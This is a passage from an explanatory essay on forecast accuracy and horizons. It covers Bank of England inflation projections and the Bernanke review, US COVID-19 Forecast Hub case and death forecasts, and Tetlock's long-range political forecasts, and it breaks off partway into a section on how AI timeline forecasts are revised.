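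All the November projections extend far beyond the three quarters for which Breitung and Knüppel could detect content. The studies in the Bank's November report put the peak effect of an interest rate change on inflation anywhere from nine months to four years later, so the MPC has to consider years that it cannot forecast well. The later figures have also served as signals about policy, which makes them closer to messages than to forecasts. In his speech *Central reservations*, the MPC member Alan Taylor (2026) describes how observers would check whether projected inflation in the second or third year was above or below 2%. If it was above, the MPC presumably thought that interest rates needed to be higher than markets expected.

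The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow market expectations. The Herald points out that the Bank's announcement can change those expectations, making the forecast out of date as soon as it is released. Taylor adds that market rates have predicted actual rates very poorly over the last twenty years, partly because they include a premium for bearing risk. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank's forecasts kept missing in the same direction. Taylor blames this partly on the market path, which made policy in the forecast tighter than anyone actually expected. To bring projected inflation back to 2% despite the tighter policy, the forecast had to include a recovery in demand, which did not happen.

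### Bernanke's criticism and what the Bank publishes now

British inflation rose above 11% in October 2022, far higher than the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. His review made twelve recommendations, including better ways to learn from past errors and to deal with structural change (Bank of England, 2024).

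Bernanke advised the Bank of England to stop publishing its fan charts, which had "weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public", according to the extract in MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. He also advised it to give the central forecast less prominence and to publish more scenarios. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports that he thought scenarios would show whether the MPC's plans were robust to uncertainty about the economy's "state and structure". A fan chart around a single model's forecast cannot show this, because every part of it assumes the same structure.

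The Bank's record was better than the size of its errors suggests. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that its inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, so rival methods had trouble with the same years. Taylor goes further, comparing calling the Bank's August 2021 forecast a failure to grading this week's homework with last week's answer key. He cites a January 2026 Bank evaluation that attributed much of the forecast's error for the end of 2022 to energy prices, which had not followed the assumed path, and to other global factors. Had the Bank known those in advance, its models would have predicted much of the inflation.

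This defence of the models is fair, but it does not help someone who used the forecast to negotiate a wage or plan a budget. That person needed to know what inflation would be, not what it would have been at some other oil price. The published interval therefore has to allow for wrong assumptions as well as a wrong model. The Bank's fan does this to some extent, since its width comes from the errors of past forecasts, whatever caused them.

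The Bank promised to act on all twelve recommendations and has since tried several formats. The April issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published after the Middle East conflict began, set out three scenarios but no central forecast. According to Taylor, this had happened only once before in recent memory, in May 2020. By November the Bank was again publishing a central projection, along with two scenarios. It still publishes the fan charts, two and a half years after Bernanke advised abolishing them.

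Taylor had defended the charts in his speech that June, arguing that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", since the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone draws it, and a bare line would look more precise than it is. Bernanke's objection is strongest against the old charts, which mixed a statistical record with the committee's opinion about risks. The current charts show only the record. They are easier to interpret and anyone can check them against later outcomes, but they no longer include any view of current risks.

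### Ordinary error and the chance of a break

The rate at which a forecast interval widens shows how quickly today's information becomes less useful. In the inflation example, the 90% interval grows from ±1.0 percentage points at one quarter to ±1.5 at four, then levels off just above ±1.6. It stops widening at about the content horizon, the lead time beyond which the model predicts no better than the long-run average, so readers can estimate that horizon from a fan chart.

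The 90% forecast interval does not show how likely it is that the model no longer applies. If there were a 2% chance that the mean was about to rise by two percentage points, the interval for eight quarters ahead would contain the outcome about 89% of the time. If the chance were 30%, it would contain the outcome about 77% of the time. The interval would look the same in both cases, because the model assumes that the mean stays at 2%.

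Basing the width on past errors, as the Bank does, solves only part of this problem. The Bank's record includes the large errors of 2022, which make the fan wider than calm years alone would. But the extra width reflects how often large shocks occurred between 2004 and 2026, and it is the same whether the next one seems remote or has already begun. The Bank also leaves out the pandemic, one of the largest shocks of that period, so the "90 out of 100" applies to a future without another event of that kind.

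Scenarios can describe a structural break, but the Bank's November report attaches no probabilities to them. Readers learn that inflation could be 5.5% at the end of 2027, but not how likely that is. Taylor would like the Bank to give some guidance on probabilities. A partial answer existed for the harshest of the April scenarios, because Bank staff had placed its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what the options market implied, so traders saw about a 5% chance of higher prices. That figure covers only energy prices, and no market trades the chance that workers and firms will respond to those prices differently than they did before.

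## COVID-19 forecasts in the United States, one to four weeks ahead

During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters in the United States predicted how many new cases, hospital admissions and deaths officials would report over the next four weeks. Their combined forecasts of deaths were more accurate than a simple baseline at every lead time from one to four weeks. Their combined forecasts of cases also beat the baseline on average, but they were so inaccurate during the largest waves that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing them.

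### How the Forecast Hub combined forecasts

CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams could use any data and any method. Some simulated how the virus spreads, while others extended recent trends. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

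For each place and week, a team submitted several values. A case forecast had seven, including a median, a low value and a high value. The team thought cases had a 2.5% chance of falling below the low value and a 2.5% chance of exceeding the high one, so the range between them is a 95% prediction interval. Every Tuesday, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined the latest submissions into an ensemble forecast, which CDC checked and published on Thursday. For most of the period, each value in the ensemble was the median of the teams' corresponding values, so one extreme model had little influence. If five teams submitted medians of 800, 900, 1,000, 1,400 and 3,000 cases, the ensemble's median was 1,000.

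The Hub's baseline used the latest weekly count as its central forecast for each of the next four weeks, with an interval based on how much the counts had changed in the past.

To compare forecasts, researchers used the weighted interval score, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score. It combines the error of the median with a penalty for each prediction interval. For a 95% interval:

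penalty = 0.025 × width of the interval + distance of the outcome outside it

If the interval is 400 to 600 cases and the outcome is 700, the penalty is 5 + 100 = 105. A wider interval of 300 to 800 would have a penalty of 12.5. If the outcome is 500, the narrow interval has the lower penalty, 5 compared with 12.5.

### The record for deaths and cases

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. For the 50 states, the ensemble's average error was 39% lower than the baseline's. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals did so 53% of the time. It was the only model that beat the baseline in every location, although it rarely made the best forecast.

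Errors grew with lead time. Across all teams, they were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. For the two teams that forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for every state, errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times as large as at one week.

In September 2021, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, a group that included the Hub's leaders, reported how well the ensemble's state-level forecasts had performed at each lead time.

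| Measure | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval, 1 week ahead | About 90% | About 90% |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval, 4 weeks ahead | 88% | Below 80% |
| Error ÷ baseline error, 1 week ahead | 0.67 | Below 1 |
| Error ÷ baseline error, 4 weeks ahead | 0.53 | Below 1, but higher than at 1 week |

Although the death forecasts became less accurate with lead time, their skill rose from 0.33 to 0.47 because the baseline got worse faster. During a wave, last week's deaths are a poor guide to deaths a month later, and in Cramer and colleagues' data the baseline's average error roughly doubled between one and four weeks ahead. The death forecasts had therefore not reached their relative horizon at four weeks.

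*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed evaluation of case forecasts, examines 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the nation. Most models were overconfident. No team's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time, and one team's 95% intervals contained it only 23% of the time.

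The ensemble beat the baseline for every state, and one model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the ensemble. But LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the waves caused by the Delta and Omicron variants, so its record does not cover two of the hardest periods to forecast.

### What happened when trends turned

Lopez and colleagues classified each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or low, based on estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting. For most teams, forecasts were worst while cases were increasing and next worst while they were decreasing. Teams generally predicted too few cases during increases and too many during decreases. They most often predicted an increase at the peak.

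During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, the ensemble's intervals fell below half even one week ahead. The no-change baseline beat most teams in the rising and falling phases, but only because its intervals were wider.

Death forecasts had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Cramer and colleagues examined several waves and found that forecasts lagged behind the trend both when deaths were rising and when they were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but the intervals were very wide.

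Scoring forecasts only at turning points, such as the weeks before surges, would give a high score to a forecaster who predicted a surge every week. A fair test also has to include the many weeks when little changed.

### How the Hub and CDC withdrew the case forecasts

On 6 September 2021, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) shortened its official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two, citing "persistent large inaccuracies" at longer lead times. Three weeks later, it shortened the case forecasts to one week and the forecasts of hospital admissions from 28 days to 14. It kept producing the longer forecasts for research but left them out of its public reports.

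Reich and colleagues explained that, for these cuts, a forecast counted as reliable enough to publish unless its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. One bad week would have been weak evidence of unreliability, because cases tend to rise and fall in many states at once, so 50 state forecasts can all miss for the same reason. Very wide intervals could pass this test easily, so the researchers also checked whether the forecasts consistently beat the baseline.

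Case forecasts beat the baseline on average even at four weeks, but only the one-week forecasts met this standard. Reich and colleagues call the standard an informal rule, and they chose it after seeing the results. They said they would want evidence from both the rise and the fall of another wave before extending the forecasts again, because forecasts three or four weeks ahead can look accurate for months and then fail.

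CDC had warned users about the case forecasts long before. Its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), updated on 5 November 2020, reported that more outcomes than expected had fallen outside the intervals. In August 2021, CDC gave a similar warning and advised caution, in a statement reproduced in *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) from HHS, its parent department. CDC was still showing forecasts for all four weeks then, with a range of 350,000 to 1.8 million cases for the fourth.

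CDC used its own criteria for showing forecasts instead of simply adopting the Hub's new limits. Reich and colleagues noted that these criteria changed over time, so CDC might show one week of case forecasts in some weeks and four in others. In October 2021, Becker's Hospital Review reported CDC case forecasts that still reached four weeks past the latest data.

CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. According to Lopez and colleagues, the last set it posted had the largest errors of the whole period. In most places, the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every lead time. In January 2022, CDC wrote that recent case forecasts had shown "low reliability" at all four lead times and that they "will not be summarized until sustained improvements in performance are observed" (reproduced in HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts*, 2022).

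The pause in case forecasts became permanent in February 2022, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023). The agency cited the period of low reliability and uncertainty about what fraction of cases the data captured as testing practices changed.

In January 2022, after case forecasts were withdrawn for low reliability, CDC still published forecasts of new deaths for the next four weeks, including 10,400 to 31,000 for the week ending 5 February. The Christian Post's *Up to 88K COVID-19 deaths, 1 million hospitalizations possible* reported that CDC withheld the national forecast of total deaths since the start of the pandemic for the same reason. That suspension was apparently brief, because CDC listed forecasts of total deaths as available by 26 January.

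Forecasts of new deaths continued until March 2023. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023), which announced their end, repeated an earlier warning against using even the ensemble to make decisions about "the possibility or timing of rapid changes in trends". It did not cite poor reliability as a reason for ending the forecasts.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Deaths lag behind reported cases, so many of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already tested positive. If 1% of people with a reported case die, on average three weeks later, a forecaster can expect about 1,000 deaths among 100,000 people whose cases are reported this week, most of them around three weeks from now. Population forecasters have a similar advantage when they predict the number of older people, because those people have already been born.

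Case forecasters had no such early signal in ordinary public health data. They had to predict infections that had not yet happened, and small errors in the growth rate compound. If a forecaster expects cases to grow by 10% a week but they grow by 30% instead, cases are 18% above the forecast after one week and 95% above it after four.

Nearly all the models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation used case counts to predict deaths. Lopez and colleagues point out that forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which used local case reports, also performed well. Deaths are predictable because they come some time after cases, but this delay also makes the forecasts less useful for controlling an outbreak, since many of the infections that lead to those deaths have already occurred.

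### New variants and changes in testing

A new variant can create a structural break for forecasters by changing both how fast cases grow and what share of patients die, as Omicron did. A study of nearly 70,000 Californian patients associated Omicron with a lower risk of severe illness. A forecaster who kept applying Delta's death rate to Omicron cases would have predicted too many deaths.

Data on variants can improve forecasts. Reich and colleagues reported that one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted upswings in cases fairly accurately, partly by using such data, but often predicted far too many cases near the peak. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a machine-learning model that outperformed the CDC ensemble over a one-year test, especially at three and four weeks. This suggests that the Hub's horizon reflected the limits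 of its models as well as the unpredictability of the epidemic.

Changes in testing altered the quantity forecasters were trying to predict. If officials record one infection in three, and then only one in five as people switch to home tests, reported cases fall by 40% even if infections stay the same. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without weeks that had revised or unusual counts and got essentially the same results, so isolated data errors do not explain the failures. But this check could not remove the effect of a gradual change in the share of infections recorded.

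### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If people read that cases will double and start avoiding crowds, cases may rise less than predicted. Cramer and colleagues call this a possible "feedback loop".

Suppose a city has 10,000 cases a week and would have 20,000 in a month if nobody changed their behaviour. For every 1,000 cases by which the published forecast exceeds the current level, people take precautions that prevent 600 cases:

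cases = 20,000 − 0.6 × (forecast − 10,000)

| Published forecast | Cases that follow | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| 14,000 | 17,600 | 3,600 |
| 16,250 | 16,250 | 0 |

The forecast of 20,000 was right about what would have happened without a reaction, but it gets the worst score. If the forecaster published 14,000 instead, people would take fewer precautions and cases would exceed 14,000. Only a forecast of 16,250 comes true, and to find it the forecaster must know how strongly people will react. That forecast would also leave the city with 2,250 more cases than the forecast of 20,000. The forecast with the best accuracy score is therefore not necessarily the one that does the most good.

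The Hub asked teams for "unconditional" forecasts, which should allow for every possible change, including the public's reaction. Cramer and colleagues found that most models instead made specific assumptions about future policies and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. When a forecast missed because its model wrongly assumed that people would carry on as before, the Hub scored it like any other miss.

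It is unclear how much people's responses to forecasts affected the COVID-19 results. People also respond to reported cases, news of full hospitals and official restrictions, so a wave can slow even if nobody reads a forecast. Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the published forecasts.

### Looking months ahead with scenarios

A separate project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, began in December 2020 and covered periods of 3 to 24 months ahead. Its organisers specified several scenarios, and each team projected what would happen under each one. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, states that the project had completed 16 rounds of projections. The scenarios usually varied two factors, such as vaccination rates, social restrictions, new variants or how quickly immunity fades. For example, two levels of vaccination and two levels of restrictions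 give four scenarios.

Teams gave probabilities within each scenario, so a 95% interval for the high-vaccination scenario describes the uncertainty if vaccination is high, not the chance that vaccination will be high. Using scenarios also addresses part of the feedback problem, because a projection that assumes people keep meeting as often as they do now is not proved wrong if they respond to it by staying at home.

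At most one of the scenarios can come true, so an evaluator first has to check how closely the assumptions matched events. Suppose a team projects 40,000 hospital admissions a month if 60% of people are vaccinated and 20,000 if 80% are. If the actual share is 70%, a reasonable comparison is about 30,000, assuming the effect is roughly linear. If admissions reach 45,000 a month and the other assumptions held, the model was probably wrong. If a new variant took over in the third month, only the first two months are a fair test of a scenario that assumed no new variant.

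This method can give modellers an excuse for any failure, because some assumption will always turn out slightly wrong. Modellers can guard against this by stating in advance how large a departure from a scenario's assumptions would invalidate it, and by checking for one before they look at the projection's errors. Even rerunning the model with the conditions that occurred does not reveal the true difference between two scenarios, such as how many admissions a vaccination campaign prevented, because only one course of events takes place.

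Before the outcome is known, users of scenario projections also have to keep checking whether the assumptions, including those about variants, still hold. In spring 2021, CDC released a report with four scenarios. Courthouse News reported that the agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the models offered "reasons to be quite hopeful for what the summer may bring". The Delta wave came that summer. Long projections could still be useful as warnings, and Reich and colleagues credit some with alerting people to the risk of summer waves.

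### What CDC publishes now

The Forecast Hub stopped accepting submissions in May 2024, and CDC's forecasting centre now runs its successor, which collects forecasts for the current week and the next three. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the agency focuses on hospital admissions because hospitals report them widely, they are more common than deaths, and hospitals can prepare for a surge by adding staff or delaying operations. CDC also supports FluSight, a similar project for influenza that began in 2013.

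The public forecasts cover a slightly shorter period. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), updated on 16 October, covers the current week and the next two. It includes hospital admissions and, since February 2026, the percentage of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, which tends to change one to two weeks before admissions do. For the week ending 24 October, the ensemble forecast was about 3,600 admissions, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. That week ended two weeks after the latest data, which ran to 10 October, but began only two days after the update. CDC warns that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends.

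## Expert forecasts of world politics over five to twenty-five years

Experts on world politics rarely state how far ahead others can trust their forecasts. Data from the psychologist Philip Tetlock do not show that experts' accuracy falls to chance at about five years, although people sometimes cite his research for that limit. In his main study, experts were only slightly less accurate three to five years ahead than one or two years ahead. In a much smaller study, specialists could pick out likely new nuclear powers 25 years ahead.

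### What Tetlock asked, and the baselines he used

Between 1984 and 2004, Tetlock collected forecasts from people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

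According to a summary of the book's methods by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. The questions covered elections, economic growth, defence spending and other subjects, and usually offered three possible outcomes. One example in Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*, is whether GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so 5, 3 and 2 points meant probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

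Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on *discrimination*, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

The easiest baseline to beat was random guessing, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Another baseline was a rule that predicted more of the same. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the rule. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts who drew on many ideas and admitted doubt did better than those who applied one big theory everywhere, who did worse than even random guessing.

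The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees (random guessers). Tetlock had avoided "dumb questions", on which any expert would have beaten a random guesser. The experts' narrow margin over chance therefore applies to the questions he chose, and they could have beaten chance by much more on a different set.

### Where the five-year limit comes from

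The claim goes back to Tetlock and Gardner's popular book *Superforecasting* (2015). In the first chapter, Tetlock writes that experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and that their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". He later writes that it "declined toward chance five years out". Neither phrase means that accuracy reached chance, but people retelling the finding can easily turn "toward chance" into "to chance". Tetlock complains that people had turned his findings into "all expert forecasts are useless".

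Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy went back to the 2005 figures in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found a smaller decline than the claim had led him to expect. The book compares only two ranges, one to two years and a longer one that mostly means three to five years. The table gives the book's scores, with a conversion into plainer units.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score | Share of variation predicted |
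|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short range | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long range | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short range | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long range | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

Random guessing would predict none of the variation. The share the experts predicted fell from 16% to 13%, and the non-experts' calibration improved slightly at long range.

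The remark about chance is easier to defend for total squared error, which rises with the calibration score and falls with the discrimination score. At short range, the experts' error was about 0.004 lower than that of someone who always gave each outcome's overall frequency as its probability. At long range it was about 0.005 higher, so by that standard the experts had passed their relative horizon. But these differences are tiny, the non-experts' results moved slightly in the opposite direction, and nobody could have known the overall frequencies in advance.

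The study also had almost no data for longer periods, because only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) states that the study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and had no data bearing directly on the question.

### Long-range questions are often different questions

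Even a large difference between the short-range and long-range scores would not have isolated the effect of time, because the questions differed too. Forecasters predicted tax rates or inflation two or five years ahead, but defence spending five or ten years ahead, so defence spending could appear only in the long-range scores.

The invented Brier scores below show how this can mislead. A *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

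| Subject | Error one year ahead | Error five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Who will govern | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Whether a border will change | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Governments and borders both become harder to forecast between one year and five, with the average error rising by 0.04 for each. Suppose that 80% of the one-year questions are about governments and 80% of the five-year questions are about borders. The average error across all questions then falls from 0.164 at one year to 0.096 at five, so forecasters seem to be more accurate over the longer period. If the proportions are reversed, the average error rises from 0.056 to 0.204, and accuracy seems to drop sharply.

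Researchers can solve this problem by scoring repeated forecasts of the same questions. For example, they could ask forecasters in 2010, 2020 and 2029 whether each of many borders will change before the end of 2030. The outcomes are the same at every lead time, so any difference in average error comes from what forecasters knew at each date.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project came closer to this. Its volunteers competed as a team in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency, and they could forecast a question repeatedly until it closed. A chart from the project, reproduced by Open Philanthropy, shows that ordinary volunteers were roughly at chance about 375 days before questions closed. The best volunteers, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did substantially better than chance that far ahead and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. This comparison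 is also imperfect, because most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so the 375-day figures probably come from a small and unusual group of long-running questions.

### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

The 2023 study used forecasts from two side projects of Tetlock's original research. The full results of these forecasts were not available until 2022. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test explosion. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same questions for a slightly different list, along with 40 questions about secessions and border changes.

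The researchers counted 4 of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group as experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 1997 group as experts on borders. In 1997, people counted as experts if they had written on the subject. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone covered about one country a minute and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers told them to enter zero for any chance closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

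By 2022, three of the candidates had become declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Change had occurred in 9 of the 40 border cases, including Sudan and Russia–Ukraine. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two baselines. One always gave a probability of zero, and the other always gave the share of cases that changed within the period.

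| Subject | Years ahead | Always zero | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

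At 25 years, proliferation experts had half the error of the frequency baseline, a skill of 0.5, while non-experts had a skill of 0.2. The baseline is demanding because it uses frequencies that nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where skill fell from about a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25.

Errors grow with the period partly because more events happen in 25 years than in 5. The same researchers allowed for this in a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), by measuring the chance that a case where the event happened had received a higher probability than a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Proliferation experts scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89, so the experts' advantage grew with the period. On borders, scores fell from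 0.86 to 0.75.

The evidence for that growing advantage is thin. Only one candidate, Pakistan, became a nuclear power within five years of being on the list, so the five-year scores depend on one event. The 25-year scores depend on three countries. In their significance tests, the researchers counted 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and period as separate cases, although many concern the same country. This probably makes the result look firmer than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose easy questions and the period was calm.

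Experts also made one large error, giving Iran an average 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, while non-experts gave it 46%.

The researchers fitted a curve to the errors and extended it to 50 and 100 years. On that curve, border forecasts would become no better than 50–50 guessing, which has a Brier score of 0.25, just after 50 years. But 50–50 guessing is a weak baseline. At 25 years, border forecasts scored 0.15, already close to the frequency baseline's 0.17, so their horizon could be much shorter when measured against that baseline.

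### Why slow change allows longer forecasts

To qualify for the study, a subject had to change in at least 5% but less than 25% of cases over 25 years. Facts about such subjects stay useful for a long time. A border with a 1% chance of changing each year has a 78% chance of staying the same for 25 years, while a government with a 25% chance of losing power each year has only a 24% chance of surviving five years.

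The questions also asked whether something would happen at any time within the period, so forecasters did not need to know the year. Tetlock and colleagues compare them to structural engineers, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can judge the risk from the slope, the soil and the foundations. For a similar reason, forecasts of weekly average weather stay accurate further ahead than daily forecasts.

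Borders also change slowly but were harder to forecast, so slow change alone does not explain the results. Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that the difference was "causal regularity". To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs technical means, a strong motive and the ability to withstand foreign pressure, and specialists can check each of these conditions. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus at once. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away; North Korea's first test came nine years later.

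Forecasters also have to turn a short-term risk into a long-term one. If the risk stays constant and each period is independent:

chance over n periods = 1 − (1 − chance in one period)ⁿ

If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this calculation requires, and proliferation experts came closest to it. The calculation is a fair standard only if the risk is constant, and a war or a change of regime can alter the risk at once.

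### Good scores from predicting no change

Always predicting that a rare event will not happen earns a good score. If 5 of 100 countries change their borders, someone who gives every country a probability of zero has a Brier score of only 0.05, despite identifying none of the five.

In the nuclear questions, experts were on the correct side of 50% in 96% of cases and non-experts in 94%, slightly better than the roughly 92% that always predicting no change would have achieved. Experts were better than non-experts at distinguishing the countries that went on to become nuclear powers from those that did not. They gave the first group an average 25-year probability of 72% and the second 9%, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

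The same problem affects election forecasts. Commentators praised the analysts who correctly predicted the winner of every US state in the 2012 presidential election. Tetlock and Gardner point out that predicting the same winner as in 2008 for each state would have been right in 48 out of 50 (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*).

For catastrophes, a good score can depend on a single event. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, and a single outcome cannot show which estimate was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events because it penalizes very low probabilities more heavily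 when the event occurs. Even with this score, judging the forecasts still requires waiting for enough events.

### Why few old forecasts can be scored

It would be quicker to check long-range forecasts that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. He looked at forecasts for at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources did not cover exactly that year or make clear what counted as a city.

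Few of the old forecasts gave probabilities, which makes it impossible to check their calibration. Most also lacked a baseline for judging how hard they were. Many projects had no plan to check the results, so it is often unclear how seriously the forecasters took accuracy. The forecasters' memories can't supply the missing information either. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts for the chance that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them in 1992–93 to recall their answers, the figures they gave were on average 31 percentage points too high, according to another passage that Slate Star Codex reproduces.

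Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but its scoring method caused new problems because the evaluators treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The evaluators marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

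Holden Karnofsky takes a kinder view of past futurists in a 2022 review titled "The track record of futurists seems … fine". The review is on the reading list of *Long-range forecasting*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. His view is compatible with Muehlhauser's complaint, which is about missing evidence and does not imply that the forecasters were bad. But a favourable review of old forecasts needs a baseline. One of Muehlhauser's examples of a precise forecast, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, only 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. The forecast assumed growth of about 1.8% a year from 1975, close to the rate at the time, so anyone who simply extended the trend would have done about as well.

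## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

A forecast of advanced AI usually gives a median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that a certain kind of system will exist. The median does not show how soon new evidence will make the forecast out of date. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts every few months since it published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had a median of about 2030 for AI that can take over AI research, and twelve weeks later his median was 2027.

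### The distance to the event and the life of the forecast

A forecaster who gives a median of 2030 in January 2026 is forecasting an event about four years away. People who use the forecast also need to know when to look for a newer one, which might be after only three months. The Climate Prediction Center's seasonal outlooks, for example, reach more than a year ahead, but the center replaces them every month.

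A median can also move when there is no news. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 15% chance of happening in any given year. The median is then about 4.3 years away, because 0.85^4.3 is about 0.5. If the forecast is made in January 2026, the median date is in spring 2030. If a year passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still 4.3 years away, so the date moves to spring 2031. A forecaster's median date can therefore move a year later every year while their estimate of the annual chance stays the same.

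The AI Futures Project does not say when its forecasts expire. The closest it has come is the tentative plan for quarterly updates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It issued forecasts on 31 December 2025 and on 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026. The first three lasted 92, 136 and 86 days before the next one replaced them, and the fourth was still the latest in early December. The August update was late partly because the team was busy with other publications, so the time between updates is a poor measure of how quickly the evidence was changing.

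### Four milestones and their medians

The project forecasts several kinds of AI, and its dates make sense only with the milestone attached.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
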